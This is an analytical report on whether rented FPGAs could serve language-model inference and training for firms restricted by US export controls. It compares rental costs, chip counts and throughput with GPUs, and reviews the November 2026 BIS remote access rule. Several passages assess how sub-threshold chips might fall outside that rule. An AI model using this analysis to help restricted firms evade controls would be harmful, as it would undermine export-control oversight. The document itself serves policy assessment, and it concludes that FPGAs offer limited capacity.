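The memory column applies to a single user generating text, and the arithmetic column to long prompts and large batches. For any other chip, including a TPU or Trainium, the break-even price is $4.30 an hour for each 1,000 gigabytes per second of memory speed, or about 3 cents an hour for each trillion 8-bit operations per second.

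Purchase prices give a rough idea of whether GPU rents are above or below break-even. The *SpeedLLM* paper listed an A100 at about $17,000 and a U280 FPGA card at $8,000. If rents followed the same ratio, an A100 would cost about $4.20 an hour, which is half its break-even price based on memory speed and less than a quarter of its break-even price based on arithmetic speed.

The difference is smaller at measured speeds, because neither kind of chip reaches its limits. In the Cruella experiment, the U55C generated 36.8 tokens per second with Llama 3.1 8B. An F2 FPGA running at that speed would produce about 132,000 tokens an hour, at roughly $15 per million. NVIDIA's A40 was 2.1 times as fast, so it would be cheaper per token at any rent below about $4.20 an hour. These figures are for one user per chip, and batching would reduce the GPU's cost per token much further.

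AWS also sells spare capacity at "spot" prices, but can take the machines back. RunsOn gives a typical spot price of $1.98 an hour for the eight-FPGA instance in Frankfurt, a tenth of the normal price and about 25 cents per FPGA. At that price, the same calculation gives less than $2 per million tokens. This could make F2 attractive for work that can stop and restart, such as labelling stored documents, as long as spare machines are available and GPUs are not similarly discounted.

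### Positron's FPGA servers

Positron, founded in 2023, has taken FPGAs further into commercial language-model work than F2 has. Its Atlas server has eight Agilex 7 FPGAs, according to eeNews Europe's *Positron raises $23.5m for FPGA-based sustainable AI*. Jon Peddie Research's *Positron jumps up to the big league investment circle* identifies them as the M-series, a version with high-bandwidth memory. Customers do not have to design anything themselves. VentureBeat's *Positron believes it has found the secret to take on Nvidia* describes Atlas as compatible with models from Hugging Face, the largest public library of open models, and able to accept requests in the same format as OpenAI's service. Positron says a 2-kilowatt server can hold a model of up to half a trillion parameters.

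Positron says it first delivered to a customer in August 2024. Its first named customers were the internet company Cloudflare and the AI cloud provider Parasail. The largest known installation is at Oracle. According to Positron's timeline, more than 50 racks were in place there by August 2026, but CNA's *AI chip startup Positron's valuation skyrockets in latest funding round* described the company in September as still deploying them. *Positron’s Asimov puts memory first* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Atlas was running in Oracle's cloud by November.

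Positron claims 3.5 times the performance per dollar of NVIDIA's H100 and up to 66% lower power use. A more specific comparison appears in IBS Electronics' *Positron AI raises $230M for memory first inference*, which cautions that nobody has independently replicated the figures:

| Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits | Positron Atlas | NVIDIA DGX H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second per user | 280 | 182 |
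| Power (watts) | 2,000 | 5,900 |
| Claimed performance per watt | 4.54× | 1× |
| Claimed performance per dollar | 3.08× | 1× |

The Atlas speed is physically plausible. The model takes up 16 gigabytes, so generating 280 tokens per second requires reading about 4,480 gigabytes per second, or 560 per FPGA. The V80's memory can deliver 820 gigabytes per second.

The comparison with the GPU server is much weaker. A DGX H200 contains eight GPUs, each with faster memory than an H100. At 182 tokens per second, one copy of the model reads about 2,900 gigabytes per second, which is less than one H100 can supply. If all eight GPUs served one user, they used at most 11% of their memory speed. If each GPU ran its own copy, the server could have served eight users at that speed, producing about 1,460 tokens per second in total and about 0.25 tokens per joule, compared with 0.14 for an Atlas serving one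 user. Atlas could also serve several users at once, but speed per user doesn't show which server does more total work.

Positron attributes its advantage to using 93% of its memory bandwidth, a figure from internal tests, and says that GPUs typically use 10% to 30%. The A40 in the Cruella experiment reached about 75% of its memory limit, so GPUs can do much better than the range Positron calls typical.

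The closest thing to an outside test of Positron's Atlas comes from Jump Trading, a financial firm. Jump's technology chief says in eWeek's *Positron Secures $230M AI Funding for $1B Valuation* that Atlas had about a third of the delay of a comparable H100 system on the tasks Jump tried. Jump bought Atlas servers before it invested in Positron, which makes the claim somewhat more credible. But Jump also co-led the funding round that the article reports, and a short delay matters more to a trading firm than the number of users a server can handle.

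ElastixAI, a Seattle start-up whose founders worked at Apple and Meta, is taking a similar approach to Positron's. It has announced an FPGA rack for language models, with first shipments planned for mid-2026. The company claims up to 50 times lower total cost than GPU servers and 80% less power, according to All About Circuits' *ElastixAI Emerges From Stealth With FPGA Approach to Gen AI Supercomputing*. Claims this large need independent measurements before readers can rely on them.

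Positron supplies the circuit with its Atlas servers, whereas F2 tenants must provide their own. If a cloud company rented Atlas servers to the public, a restricted user could run an open language model on FPGAs without employing hardware engineers. The servers would be less suited to adapting or training a model, because Positron designed them for inference.

### Positron's move to a custom chip

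Positron's next system, Titan, will contain four or eight custom chips called Asimov. Jon Peddie Research describes the company's plan as "FPGA-first, ASIC-second", meaning that it tries out a design on FPGAs and then turns it into fixed circuits. This order let Positron launch a product before raising the much larger sum needed to develop a custom chip. VentureBeat reports that the company launched Atlas 15 months after its founding with only $12.5 million in early funding. In September 2026 it raised $875 million, partly to complete Asimov.

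Fixed circuits give Positron more speed per chip than FPGAs do. Positron lists a clock speed of 2 gigahertz for its Asimov chip, several times that of the FPGA designs in the previous sections. It lists usable memory bandwidth of 2,760 gigabytes per second, about five times what each Atlas FPGA needs to reach the company's claimed speed with Llama 3.1 8B. A single Asimov chip will hold up to 2.3 terabytes, enough for all of Kimi K3.

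Asimov will use LPDDR5X, a cheaper and slower type of memory common in smartphones, partly because high-bandwidth memory is scarce. Deutscher (2026) explains in *Chipmaker Positron nabs $875M to speed up inference with consumer-grade memory* that demand for high-bandwidth memory far exceeds supply. Patel and Singh cite a forecast by the International Energy Agency that the shortage will last until at least the end of 2027. The shortage could also limit the supply of FPGAs like those in F2 and Atlas, which use high-bandwidth memory.

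Asimov's advantages are still projections. Positron claims five times as many tokens per dollar and per watt as NVIDIA's Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, and up to 26 times as many tokens per dollar as a Blackwell rack. Deutscher notes that the Blackwell figure comes from simulations. ServerNews' *Без дефицитной HBM* cites a calculation by The Register, a technology news site, that a Rubin GPU using only 30% of its peak memory bandwidth of 22,000 gigabytes per second would still read data about 2.4 times as fast as Asimov. The schedule has also slipped. Positron originally planned to launch Titan in 2026, but CNA now gives the second half of 2027 as the target for Asimov's production.

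The change would probably bring the product under entry 3A090. Atlas's FPGAs are likely to be sub-threshold chips, like the other FPGAs scored earlier, and eight of them in a server do not make it a covered computer. ServerNews describes Asimov as having a grid of 512 by 512 multipliers running at 2 gigahertz. If each multiplier completes one 16-bit step per tick, the chip does 524 trillion steps per second:

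TPP = 2 × 524 × 16 ≈ 16,800

This is slightly above the H100's score and three and a half times the limit in paragraph a.1. If the grid reached its full rate only with 4-bit numbers, the chip's TPP would still be about 4,200, and its export status would depend on its performance density. By moving away from FPGAs to become more competitive, Positron would therefore lose whatever export advantage they gave it.

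### TPUs, Trainium and other custom chips for rent

Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium also compete with NVIDIA's GPUs in the cloud, but they are custom chips rather than FPGAs. Patel and Singh date the release of Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, to November 2025, a month before Amazon began shipping Trainium3. Customers may soon have more places to rent TPUs. In May 2026, The Information's *Amazon’s Nvidia Alternative Starts Winning Over AI Developers* reported that Google and the investment firm Blackstone would create a TPU cloud provider.

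Entry 3A090 applies the same limits to alternative chips as to GPUs. The H100 scores more than three times the main limit, and Google built Ironwood and Amazon built Trainium3 to compete with GPUs that are faster still. A customer who rents either one instead of an NVIDIA GPU is therefore very probably still using a covered chip.

AWS's specifications also list older or smaller custom accelerators. One instance has eight first-generation Gaudi chips, made by Intel's Habana unit, with 32 gigabytes of memory each. Another has eight Qualcomm AI100 inference chips with about 15 gigabytes each. Any such chip below the limits would have the same legal status as an F2 FPGA. It would also come with the maker's AI software instead of a blank circuit, so it could well be the easier choice for a user seeking sub-threshold computing power.

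In October 2026, SambaNova (2026) announced that Oracle planned to offer the SN50, SambaNova's Reconfigurable Dataflow Unit. Despite the name, SambaNova built this chip specifically for AI, and it is not a general-purpose FPGA. The company recommends using it to generate text while GPUs process the prompts. Its export status depends on its score, as with any other AI chip.

### How many FPGAs are in stock

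Public price lists give an instance's price and the regions that offer it, but not how many machines each region has, how many are free, or how many the provider would rent to a single customer. The eight regions CloudPrice lists could contain a few dozen F2 servers or many thousands. The 90% spot discount in Frankfurt suggests that some large F2 instances are idle there, but Amazon could offer that discount whether it had ten spare machines or a thousand.

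Select's *Positron AI*, a page soliciting investments in the company, puts Oracle's Atlas order at 344 servers for $50.36 million, though this is unconfirmed. That would be about $146,000 per server and 2,752 FPGAs in total. The server count is consistent with the reported 50 racks, at about seven servers each. If every server matched Positron's claimed speed with Llama 3.1 8B, together they would read memory at about the advertised maximum speed of 460 H100s. They would match far fewer H100s at processing prompts or training.

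A tenant would need about 7,300 F2 FPGAs, or 910 of the largest instances, to match the memory bandwidth of 1,000 H100s. Renting them at the Frankfurt price would cost about $18,000 an hour, assuming Amazon had that many available.

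## Training experiments and a calculation of scale

Researchers have trained only small neural networks on FPGAs. The largest transformer (the type of network behind current language models) in the experiments below had about 23 million parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1, at 405 billion, has about 17,000 times as many. Nobody has tried training near frontier scale on FPGAs, so the number of chips it would take has to be calculated. The result rules out frontier training on any FPGAs that customers can rent today, but not small fine-tuning jobs.

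### What training adds

Inference needs only a forward pass through the layers. Training adds two steps, passing the errors back and calculating the change to each parameter, and each takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass. *FPDeep* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) therefore counts three times as many operations per layer for training as for inference. For the same reason, the rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token for training, compared with two for inference.

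Training also needs far more memory. Jang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Smart-Infinity*, give the sizes for the usual method, which does most calculations with 16-bit numbers but keeps a 32-bit copy of every parameter so that tiny corrections don't get lost in rounding:

| Stored during training | Bytes per parameter | Model with 8 billion parameters (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters at 16 bits | 2 | 16 |
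| Gradients (the calculated direction and size of each change) | 4 | 32 |
| Optimizer state (the 32-bit copy and two running averages of past gradients) | 12 | 96 |
| Total | 18 | 144 |

One V80 card can run this model at 8 bits with room to spare, but training it would take five.

The table leaves out activations, the intermediate results of each layer. During inference the chip can discard most of them, but in training the backward pass uses them again. Developers often store only some and recalculate the rest, which saves memory but adds arithmetic. Activations then need not take up most of the memory. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) gives a figure of about 0.76 terabytes for the activations of a model with 10 trillion parameters. The other data stored during training would fill 180 terabytes, at 18 bytes per parameter.

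The survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) reports that full training on FPGAs is rare because of these memory demands, because FPGAs have lower peak speeds than high-end GPUs, and because low-precision training is hard to keep stable. Training methods also change quickly, and each change may need a new circuit. The survey suggests using FPGAs for inference and GPUs or TPUs for training.

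### A transformer trained in compressed form

In *Ultra Memory-Efficient On-FPGA Training of Transformers via Tensor-Compressed Optimization*, Tian, Lu and colleagues (2025) present what they describe as the first FPGA accelerator for training a whole transformer. They avoided the memory problem by never storing the full model. An ordinary table in their network has 768 rows and 768 columns, or 589,824 numbers, and they replaced it with a chain of six small blocks that contain 4,896 numbers in total. Multiplying the blocks together would recreate a full table, but the chip multiplies its input by the blocks directly, and training adjusts only the blocks. They calculate that this takes about 1/22 of the usual arithmetic for a text of 32 tokens.

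Compression shrank their largest model from 93.5 megabytes to 1.8, so all its parameters fitted in the on-chip memory of AMD's Alveo U50 card. The network learned to classify requests from customers booking flights and to pick out details in them. It was about as accurate as an uncompressed network on both tasks. The table gives the time for one pass through the training data.

| Parameters before compression | U50, compressed (seconds) | NVIDIA RTX 3090, compressed (seconds) | RTX 3090, ordinary training (seconds) |
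|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 191 | 129 | 47 |
| 16 million | 335 | 222 | 77 |
| 23 million | 482 | 324 | 108 |

The FPGA took more than four times as long as a consumer GPU using ordinary training. It drew about 27 watts and the GPU drew 150, so the GPU used 1.3 to 1.4 times as much energy. Tian and colleagues also report that a GPU used up to 4.0 times as much energy as the FPGA, but that GPU was running compressed training, which GPUs do badly because it consists of many small multiplications that must be done in sequence. The FPGA's times and power come from design software, not from runs on a physical card.

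The comparison also favors the FPGA because both chips trained on one short sentence at a time, and larger batches would have sped up the GPU considerably. The flight-booking data has roughly 5,000 training sentences, or about 160,000 tokens at 32 per sentence. By the rule of thumb, one pass with the largest model takes about 2.2 × 10¹³ operations. The GPU took 108 seconds, so it ran at about 0.2 trillion operations per second, well under 1% of its peak. The FPGA did the equivalent of only about 0.05 trillion ordinary operations per second. A better design could improve on that, since this one ran at only 100 megahertz and used 40% of the chip's DSP blocks.

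Compression this strong is unlikely to work for a general language model, which has to learn much more than flight bookings. *Beyond MACs* (2025) used a related method, together with 8-bit numbers, on image-recognition networks. ResNet-18 lost 0.7 percentage points of accuracy on an easy set of images and 2.1 on a harder one, and a small vision transformer lost 2.7 on the easy set. *Beyond MACs* also shows that one FPGA circuit can handle both the forward and the backward calculations.

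### Other training experiments

Most other recent projects are smaller still. *InstantFT* (2025) fine-tunes a network similar to LeNet-5, a classic digit-recognition network with about 60,000 parameters. *An FPGA-based On-device Fine-tuning Accelerator for Edge CNN Adaptation* (Fan and Tang, 2026), a student thesis, also adapts image networks on small devices. *NeuronFabric* (2026) proposes training a transformer of 334,000 parameters entirely in an FPGA's on-chip memory, but reports no FPGA measurements. The models are small partly because these projects are meant for sensors, robots and other devices that have to learn on the spot, so the researchers had little reason to try large ones.

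FPDeep comes closer to a data-centre cluster. Geng and colleagues arranged FPGAs in a chain, gave each a share of the layers, and passed data from one to the next in a continuous stream. They report that speed grew in proportion to the number of FPGAs up to 100, with 6.4 times the energy efficiency of comparable GPU servers. The largest of their three image networks, VGG-19, has about 144 million parameters. The speeds come from a simulator. Each FPGA also needed a link of 250 gigabits per second, while Amazon's F2 provides 12.5 gigabits per second of network capacity per FPGA, a twentieth of that.

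*Smart-Infinity* trains much larger models, but its FPGAs only assist a GPU. When a model's training data doesn't fit in the GPU's memory or the server's, developers can keep the optimizer state on storage drives. Transfers to and from the drives then take up most of the training time, more than 88% in Jang and colleagues' measurements. They used drives with a small built-in FPGA that updates the parameters where they are stored. With ten such drives, training a 33-billion-parameter model ran 1.88 times as fast as with ordinary drives. The gain came from the short path between each drive and its FPGA. The GPU still did the forward and backward passes, which contain nearly all the arithmetic, so a user without GPUs could not copy this approach.

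| Work | Largest network | Parameters | Work done by the FPGAs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *NeuronFabric* | Transformer | 334,000 | All training | Proposal |
| Tian and colleagues | Transformer | 23 million before compression | All training | Design software |
| Geng and colleagues | Image network | 144 million | All training | Simulation |
| Jang and colleagues | Language model | 33 billion | Parameter updates only | Measured |

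The gap with the frontier is even larger in total computation than in parameters. Tian and colleagues trained for 40 passes through the data in their accuracy test. Training their largest model for that many passes would take about 9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, roughly one ten-billionth of the computation in a 10²⁵ FLOP run.

### How many chips a large run needs

The number of chips follows from a short formula:

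chips = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds)

Suppose a developer wants to complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, which is 7.8 million seconds. A hypothetical FPGA with a peak of 50 trillion FLOP/s and 30% utilisation performs 15 trillion FLOP/s, or 1.17 × 10²⁰ FLOP in 90 days, so the run needs about 86,000 of them. An H100 with a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and 40% utilisation performs 396 trillion FLOP/s, so the run needs about 3,250 of them.

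Fifty trillion FLOP/s is a generous estimate for an FPGA at the precision that training needs. The V80's DSP blocks reach only about 22 trillion FLOP/s in 32-bit floating point. The FPGA in Amazon's F2 is older and has 9,024 DSP blocks. If each did one 16-bit multiply-accumulate step per clock cycle at 500 MHz, the chip would peak at about 9 trillion FLOP/s. Reaching even that peak would require the lookup tables to handle the rest of the floating-point work at full speed.

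The table also includes a larger run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimate for xAI's Grok 4 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models. Its calculations use 100 watts for each FPGA and 700 watts, NVIDIA's maximum rating, for each H100, and exclude the servers around them.

| Chip | Peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Utilisation | Chips for 10²⁵ FLOP | Power for 10²⁵ (megawatts) | Chips for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
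|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary FPGA | 50 | 30% | 86,000 | 9 | 4.3 million |
| F2 FPGA | 9 | 30% | 476,000 | 48 | 24 million |
| NVIDIA H100 | 989 | 40% | 3,250 | 2.3 | 163,000 |

At F2's Virginia price of $1.98 per FPGA-hour, the smaller run would cost about $2.0 billion. H100s would be cheaper at any rent below $290 an hour, and at an assumed $3 an hour they would cost about $21 million. At F2's discounted spot price in Frankfurt, the smaller run would cost around $255 million on FPGAs, but a buyer could not expect to get half a million machines at that price, because Amazon sets it to sell spare capacity. The Grok 4-sized run would cost about $100 billion on F2 at the Virginia price.

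Even if each FPGA drew only 27 watts, like the slow design by Tian and colleagues, 476,000 of them would use more than five times as much power as the H100s.

Utilisation is the most uncertain number in the calculation, since nobody has measured it for large-scale training on FPGAs. It matters less than one might expect:

| Utilisation of the F2 FPGA | FPGAs for 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days | Rental cost |
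|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.43 million | $6.1 billion |
| 30% | 476,000 | $2.0 billion |
| 60% | 238,000 | $1.0 billion |
| 100% | 143,000 | $0.6 billion |

Even a perfect FPGA design would need 44 times as many chips as H100s running at 40% of peak speed. Training with 8-bit numbers would help more. If the F2 chip matched the V80's maximum of 65 trillion operations per second with 8-bit whole numbers, the run would need about 66,000 FPGAs at 30% of peak. But an H100 also doubles its speed at 8 bits, so the number of H100s would fall to about 1,600.

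A smaller target is more feasible but still expensive. Training OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, according to Patel and Singh. Repeating that in 90 days would take about 15,000 F2 FPGAs and $63 million, or 101 H100s and about $650,000 at $3 an hour each. Oracle's unconfirmed order from Positron would contain 2,752 FPGAs. That many F2 FPGAs would perform 5.8 × 10²² FLOP in 90 days, about two-thirds of the computation used to train the smallest version of Llama 2, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters.

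### Too many chips for one batch

Dividing a run among hundreds of thousands of chips causes problems that the formula leaves out. Training a model with 70 billion parameters would reach 10²⁵ FLOP after about 24 trillion tokens. At 18 bytes per parameter, one copy of the model takes up 1,260 gigabytes and needs 80 F2 FPGAs with 16 gigabytes of fast memory each. The activations would have to go into the slower memory. The 476,000 FPGAs then hold about 5,950 copies, and each batch of text has to be split among them.

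If a batch has 16 million tokens, each copy of the model gets about 2,700. The 80 FPGAs in a copy hold different layers, so only one works at a time unless the tokens are split into pieces that pass through in sequence. Splitting them into 80 pieces would keep the FPGAs busy about half the time. The 30% utilisation assumed above is therefore probably too high for a run this size. A cluster of 3,250 H100s would hold only about 200 copies, each with some 79,000 tokens per batch, which would be much easier to divide.

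The developer could use larger batches, but past a certain size they make training less effective. Geng and colleagues cite tests on small image networks in which large batches reduced accuracy on new images from 80.0% to 77.3% in one case and from 63.0% to 57.8% in another. They designed FPDeep partly to avoid large batches.

The copies also have to combine their gradients after every batch. Each FPGA holds the gradients for 875 million parameters, or 1.75 gigabytes at 16 bits, and has to send about twice that amount under standard methods of combining them. Sending this over a 12.5-gigabit-per-second link takes 2.2 seconds, while the calculations for the batch take 5.2 seconds. If the FPGAs could not do both at once, the 90-day run would take about 129 days.

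### What low-communication training saves

One reply to these objections is that developers no longer need tightly connected chips. DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, divides the chips into groups that each train their own copy of the model. Each group trains alone for several hundred steps, 500 in the main experiments. The groups then combine their parameter changes and continue from the same updated model. This cuts the traffic between groups by a factor of about 500. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, spreads out the remaining traffic by sending part of the parameters at a time while training continues.

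This helps someone renting chips, because the groups can be in different data centres or with different cloud companies, and ordinary internet links may be enough to connect them. A user who could find only a few thousand FPGAs in each place could in principle combine them.

In the example above, letting each of the 5,950 copies train alone between exchanges would at best cut communication from 2.2 seconds per batch to a few thousandths of a second, and the run would again take 90 days instead of 129. But the developer would still need 476,000 FPGAs, because each chip would have as much arithmetic to do as before. Later versions of DiLoCo could not save much more time on communication, because it would already take almost no time.

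In practice the saving would be smaller. The original experiments mostly used eight groups, and adding more brought diminishing returns. Each of the eight groups would contain about 744 copies of the model on 59,500 FPGAs. Those copies would still have to exchange gradients after every batch, so the 2.2 seconds would remain. Only the traffic between groups would fall.

Each group also needs enough memory to hold a whole copy of the model, its gradients and its optimizer state. DiLoCo adds a little more, because each group must also store the parameters from the last synchronization. At 18 bytes per parameter, a single F2 FPGA has enough fast memory to train a model with fewer than 900 million parameters, so a scattered collection of single FPGAs could train only small models. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the smallest possible group is 80 FPGAs, which need good links because they pass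 activations and errors to one another during every batch.

The method also works at least as well with GPUs. Sixteen 80-gigabyte H100s can hold the same model, so a user with scattered GPUs needs far fewer chips than one with FPGAs and can keep each group in two ordinary servers. Low-communication training makes it easier to combine chips from many places, but it does not narrow the gap between an FPGA and a GPU.

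### Fine-tuning an existing model

Modest jobs are feasible, however. The small adaptation described at the start, with an 8-billion-parameter model and 100 million tokens, takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At 30% utilisation, one instance with eight F2 FPGAs would finish in about 62 hours and cost roughly $1,200 at the Frankfurt price. An H100 would take 3.4 hours and cost about $10 at $3 an hour. The job would cost more than a hundred times as much on the FPGAs, but a company or government agency that had no other option could easily afford it.

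Adjusting every parameter would need 144 gigabytes of memory, plus room for activations, and that instance has only 128 gigabytes of fast memory. Most users would choose LoRA, a method that freezes the original parameters and trains small added tables. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, LoRA might add two tables, one with 4,096 rows and 8 columns and the other with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many as the original. Only these added numbers need gradients and optimizer state.

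LoRA saves much less arithmetic than memory. *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think* (2025) describes the arithmetic for each layer. Data still passes forward through the full table, and errors still pass back through it. LoRA skips only calculating changes to the table itself, so about two-thirds of the arithmetic remains. The job on eight FPGAs would take about 41 hours and cost about $800.

QLoRA goes further by compressing the frozen parameters. *A Web-Based Solution for Federated Learning with LLM-Based Automation* (2024) reports that it reduces the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model from more than 780 gigabytes to less than 48. At the same ratio of memory to parameters, an 8-billion-parameter model would need about 6 gigabytes, which fits in the fast memory of one F2 FPGA. If each of the eight FPGAs held its own copy of the model, they would exchange only the gradients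 of the small added tables, so the slow network would hardly matter.

The user lacks a circuit for fine-tuning a large language model. None of the experiments above fine-tuned a language model on FPGAs alone, and the designs that run models with billions of parameters do only the forward pass. Adding the backward pass looks like difficult but ordinary engineering, since that pass is also mostly matrix multiplication. *InstantFT* simplifies the backward pass by connecting all the added tables directly to the network's last layer, so that errors don't travel back through the whole network. It is unclear whether that shortcut would work well in a large language model.

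A user might try to avoid the backward pass. MeZO, a method for fine-tuning with little memory, changes the parameters slightly at random, runs the model forward, and checks whether its predictions improved. An existing inference circuit could do most of this. But Park, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Efficient Structured Backpropagation for On-Device LLM Fine-Tuning*, found almost no correlation between MeZO's estimated gradients and the true ones, which they say explains why it learns so slowly. The many extra forward passes would add serious delay on a chip that is already slow. Their own method keeps the backward pass but reduces its peak memory from 361 megabytes to 136 for a model with half a billion parameters. Such savings would suit an FPGA, though they did not test one.

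Fine-tuning a larger, 70-billion-parameter model with LoRA on the same 100 million tokens would also be possible, taking eight F2 FPGAs about 15 days and costing around $7,000 in rental. With QLoRA's compression, the model would need about 52 gigabytes, less than half the instance's fast memory. The engineers who designed the circuit would probably cost far more than the rental. One H100 would take about 20 hours to do the same job.

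## Legal texts on renting chips remotely

Running a language model or fine-tuning a small one on rented FPGAs looks feasible, so a restricted firm could have some use for them if the law lets it rent them. The remote access rule of November 2026 does not appear to cover FPGAs below the 3A090 limits, though this is less certain for FPGAs in data centres that also house faster chips.

### Cloud computing before November 2026

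In January 2009, BIS advised that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations. It confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, quotes BIS's reasoning that the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS treated hosted software similarly. A foreign customer could run a program on an American server without causing an export if they could not download it and received no code or controlled technology.

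In October 2023, BIS tried to stop Chinese companies from obtaining AI chips through third countries. Section 744.23(a)(3) of the regulations began to require a licence for covered chips going to other countries "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS gave the example of a Chinese cloud provider located abroad. But the law firm Sheppard points out in *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) that the text did not expressly address whether a chip was also "for" a Chinese company that rented it from a foreign owner. Many companies concluded that rental was legal, and data centres in Southeast Asia grew partly to serve Chinese customers.

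In January 2026, BIS relaxed its policy on some direct sales from the United States to China and Macau, moving certain chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if they met other conditions. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS names NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of 20,919, while NVIDIA's B200 exceeds both limits. The version in the Federal Register (2026) kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites outside China. Under that version, a Chinese company could get case-by-case review for H200s in Shanghai, but not for the same chips in its own data centre in Malaysia. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes case-by-case review as also open to companies headquartered in China, so BIS may since have softened this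 restriction.

On 12 January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the *Remote Access Security Act* by 369 to 22. The bill would add "remote access" to the activities that the Commerce Department may regulate under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item over a network from another location, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that this use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill would let BIS write rules on remote access and extend the existing penalties to anyone who broke them, but it would not itself ban any rental. The department would have to keep two congressional committees informed, but would not need their approval.

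The bill still needed the Senate's approval after the House vote, and WilmerHale reported on 18 November 2026 that it had not become law. If it doesn't become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

### How the remote access rule works

BIS issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) without waiting for the Senate. It is an interim final rule, which takes effect at once and invites comments afterwards, in this case until 19 January 2027. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" (SI) for AI, as an executive order requires. BIS says in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. WilmerHale takes this unusual statement as a sign that government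 agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule.

The new section 744.24 requires a licence when four things are true:

1. The goods are in entry 3A090 or 4A090, are related products that meet the same limits, or are software or technology for them. High-bandwidth memory, in paragraph c of 3A090, does not count.
2. Somebody exports the goods, re-exports them, or transfers them within a foreign country.
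3. The goods are going to a data centre that gives restricted firms access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", or will do so.
4. The party sending or transferring the goods has "knowledge" of this.

Restricted firms here are companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the individual chips' scores. WilmerHale's description suggests that BIS counts the access of all restricted firms at a data centre together, so two firms renting 400 H100s each would together exceed the limit. However, in one passage of the rule's introduction, BIS refers to computing power for "an entity", which might mean each firm has its own limit.

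Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a chip seller cannot protect itself by not asking. BIS expects the seller to obtain information about the data centre's own customer checks, including whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls its customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes the seller has knowledge until the seller resolves the problem. The checks are broader than the licence test, which depends on headquarters and ultimate parents. For example, they should reveal a Chinese investment fund's small stake in a Singaporean company even if the fund isn't the company's ultimate parent. Holland & Knight thinks the rule may require companies to consider control as well as ownership when identifying an ultimate parent.

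A data centre provides access "for" a Chinese firm if its customer trains models for that firm, helps to train them, or supplies it with models, even if the customer has no Chinese owner. Read literally, this might cover a developer that rents chips in Norway and sells a finished model to a customer in China.

Data centres count together towards a limit if their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough, so buildings in different countries can fall under the same limit.

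Data centre operators also have duties after the chips arrive. If an operator starts supplying restricted firms above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, even though no chip has moved. The operator then needs a licence, even if it took no part in importing the chips. The seller must warn buyers of this in advance. A covered chip remains subject to the rule when it is put into a foreign-made server, because section 744.24 disregards the usual allowance for small amounts of American content.

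Data centres that already provided a "significant" volume of computing power to restricted firms must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days from the rule's start. Those that continue to provide it without a licence "face future export restrictions". BIS did not define "significant" for this purpose. A&O Shearman and WilmerHale both think the 12 million limit probably applies.

No licence exceptions apply to section 744.24, and BIS reviews applications case by case. The main exclusion is for "commercial recommender systems", tools that only rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. The exclusion requires a report to BIS for each such arrangement. It could cover a system that chooses which shoes an online shop shows a customer, but not a language model that writes descriptions of the shoes, because the definition leaves out any system that generates text, images, audio,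 video or software.

The rule also requires a licence for covered chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them, unless the recipient has an American headquarters or parent. Sellers using this exception must report to BIS monthly.

### The limit in GPUs and FPGAs

The table shows how many chips of each type it takes to exceed the limit of 12 million. The scores for the B300, B200 and MI325X come from the National Law Review, and the others come from the earlier calculations. The VU19P scored about 200 with 3,840 DSP blocks. Amazon's F2 FPGA has 9,024 blocks of the same type, so it should score a little under 500.

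| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 15,840 | 758 |
| AMD VCK5000 (FPGA) | 1,160 | 10,345, if they count |
| AMD Alveo V80 (FPGA) | 694 | 17,292, if they count |
| Amazon F2's FPGA | about 480 | about 25,000, if they count |

On the assumptions of the previous section, 758 H100s could do about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training in 90 days, so they would need more than a year to reach 10²⁵. The 25,000 F2 FPGAs could do about 5 × 10²³ in the same 90 days, less than a quarter of the H100s' total, and renting them for that time would cost about $107 million at the Virginia price. So even if BIS counted FPGAs at their full score, a restricted firm would get much less training from its allowance with FPGAs than with H100s.

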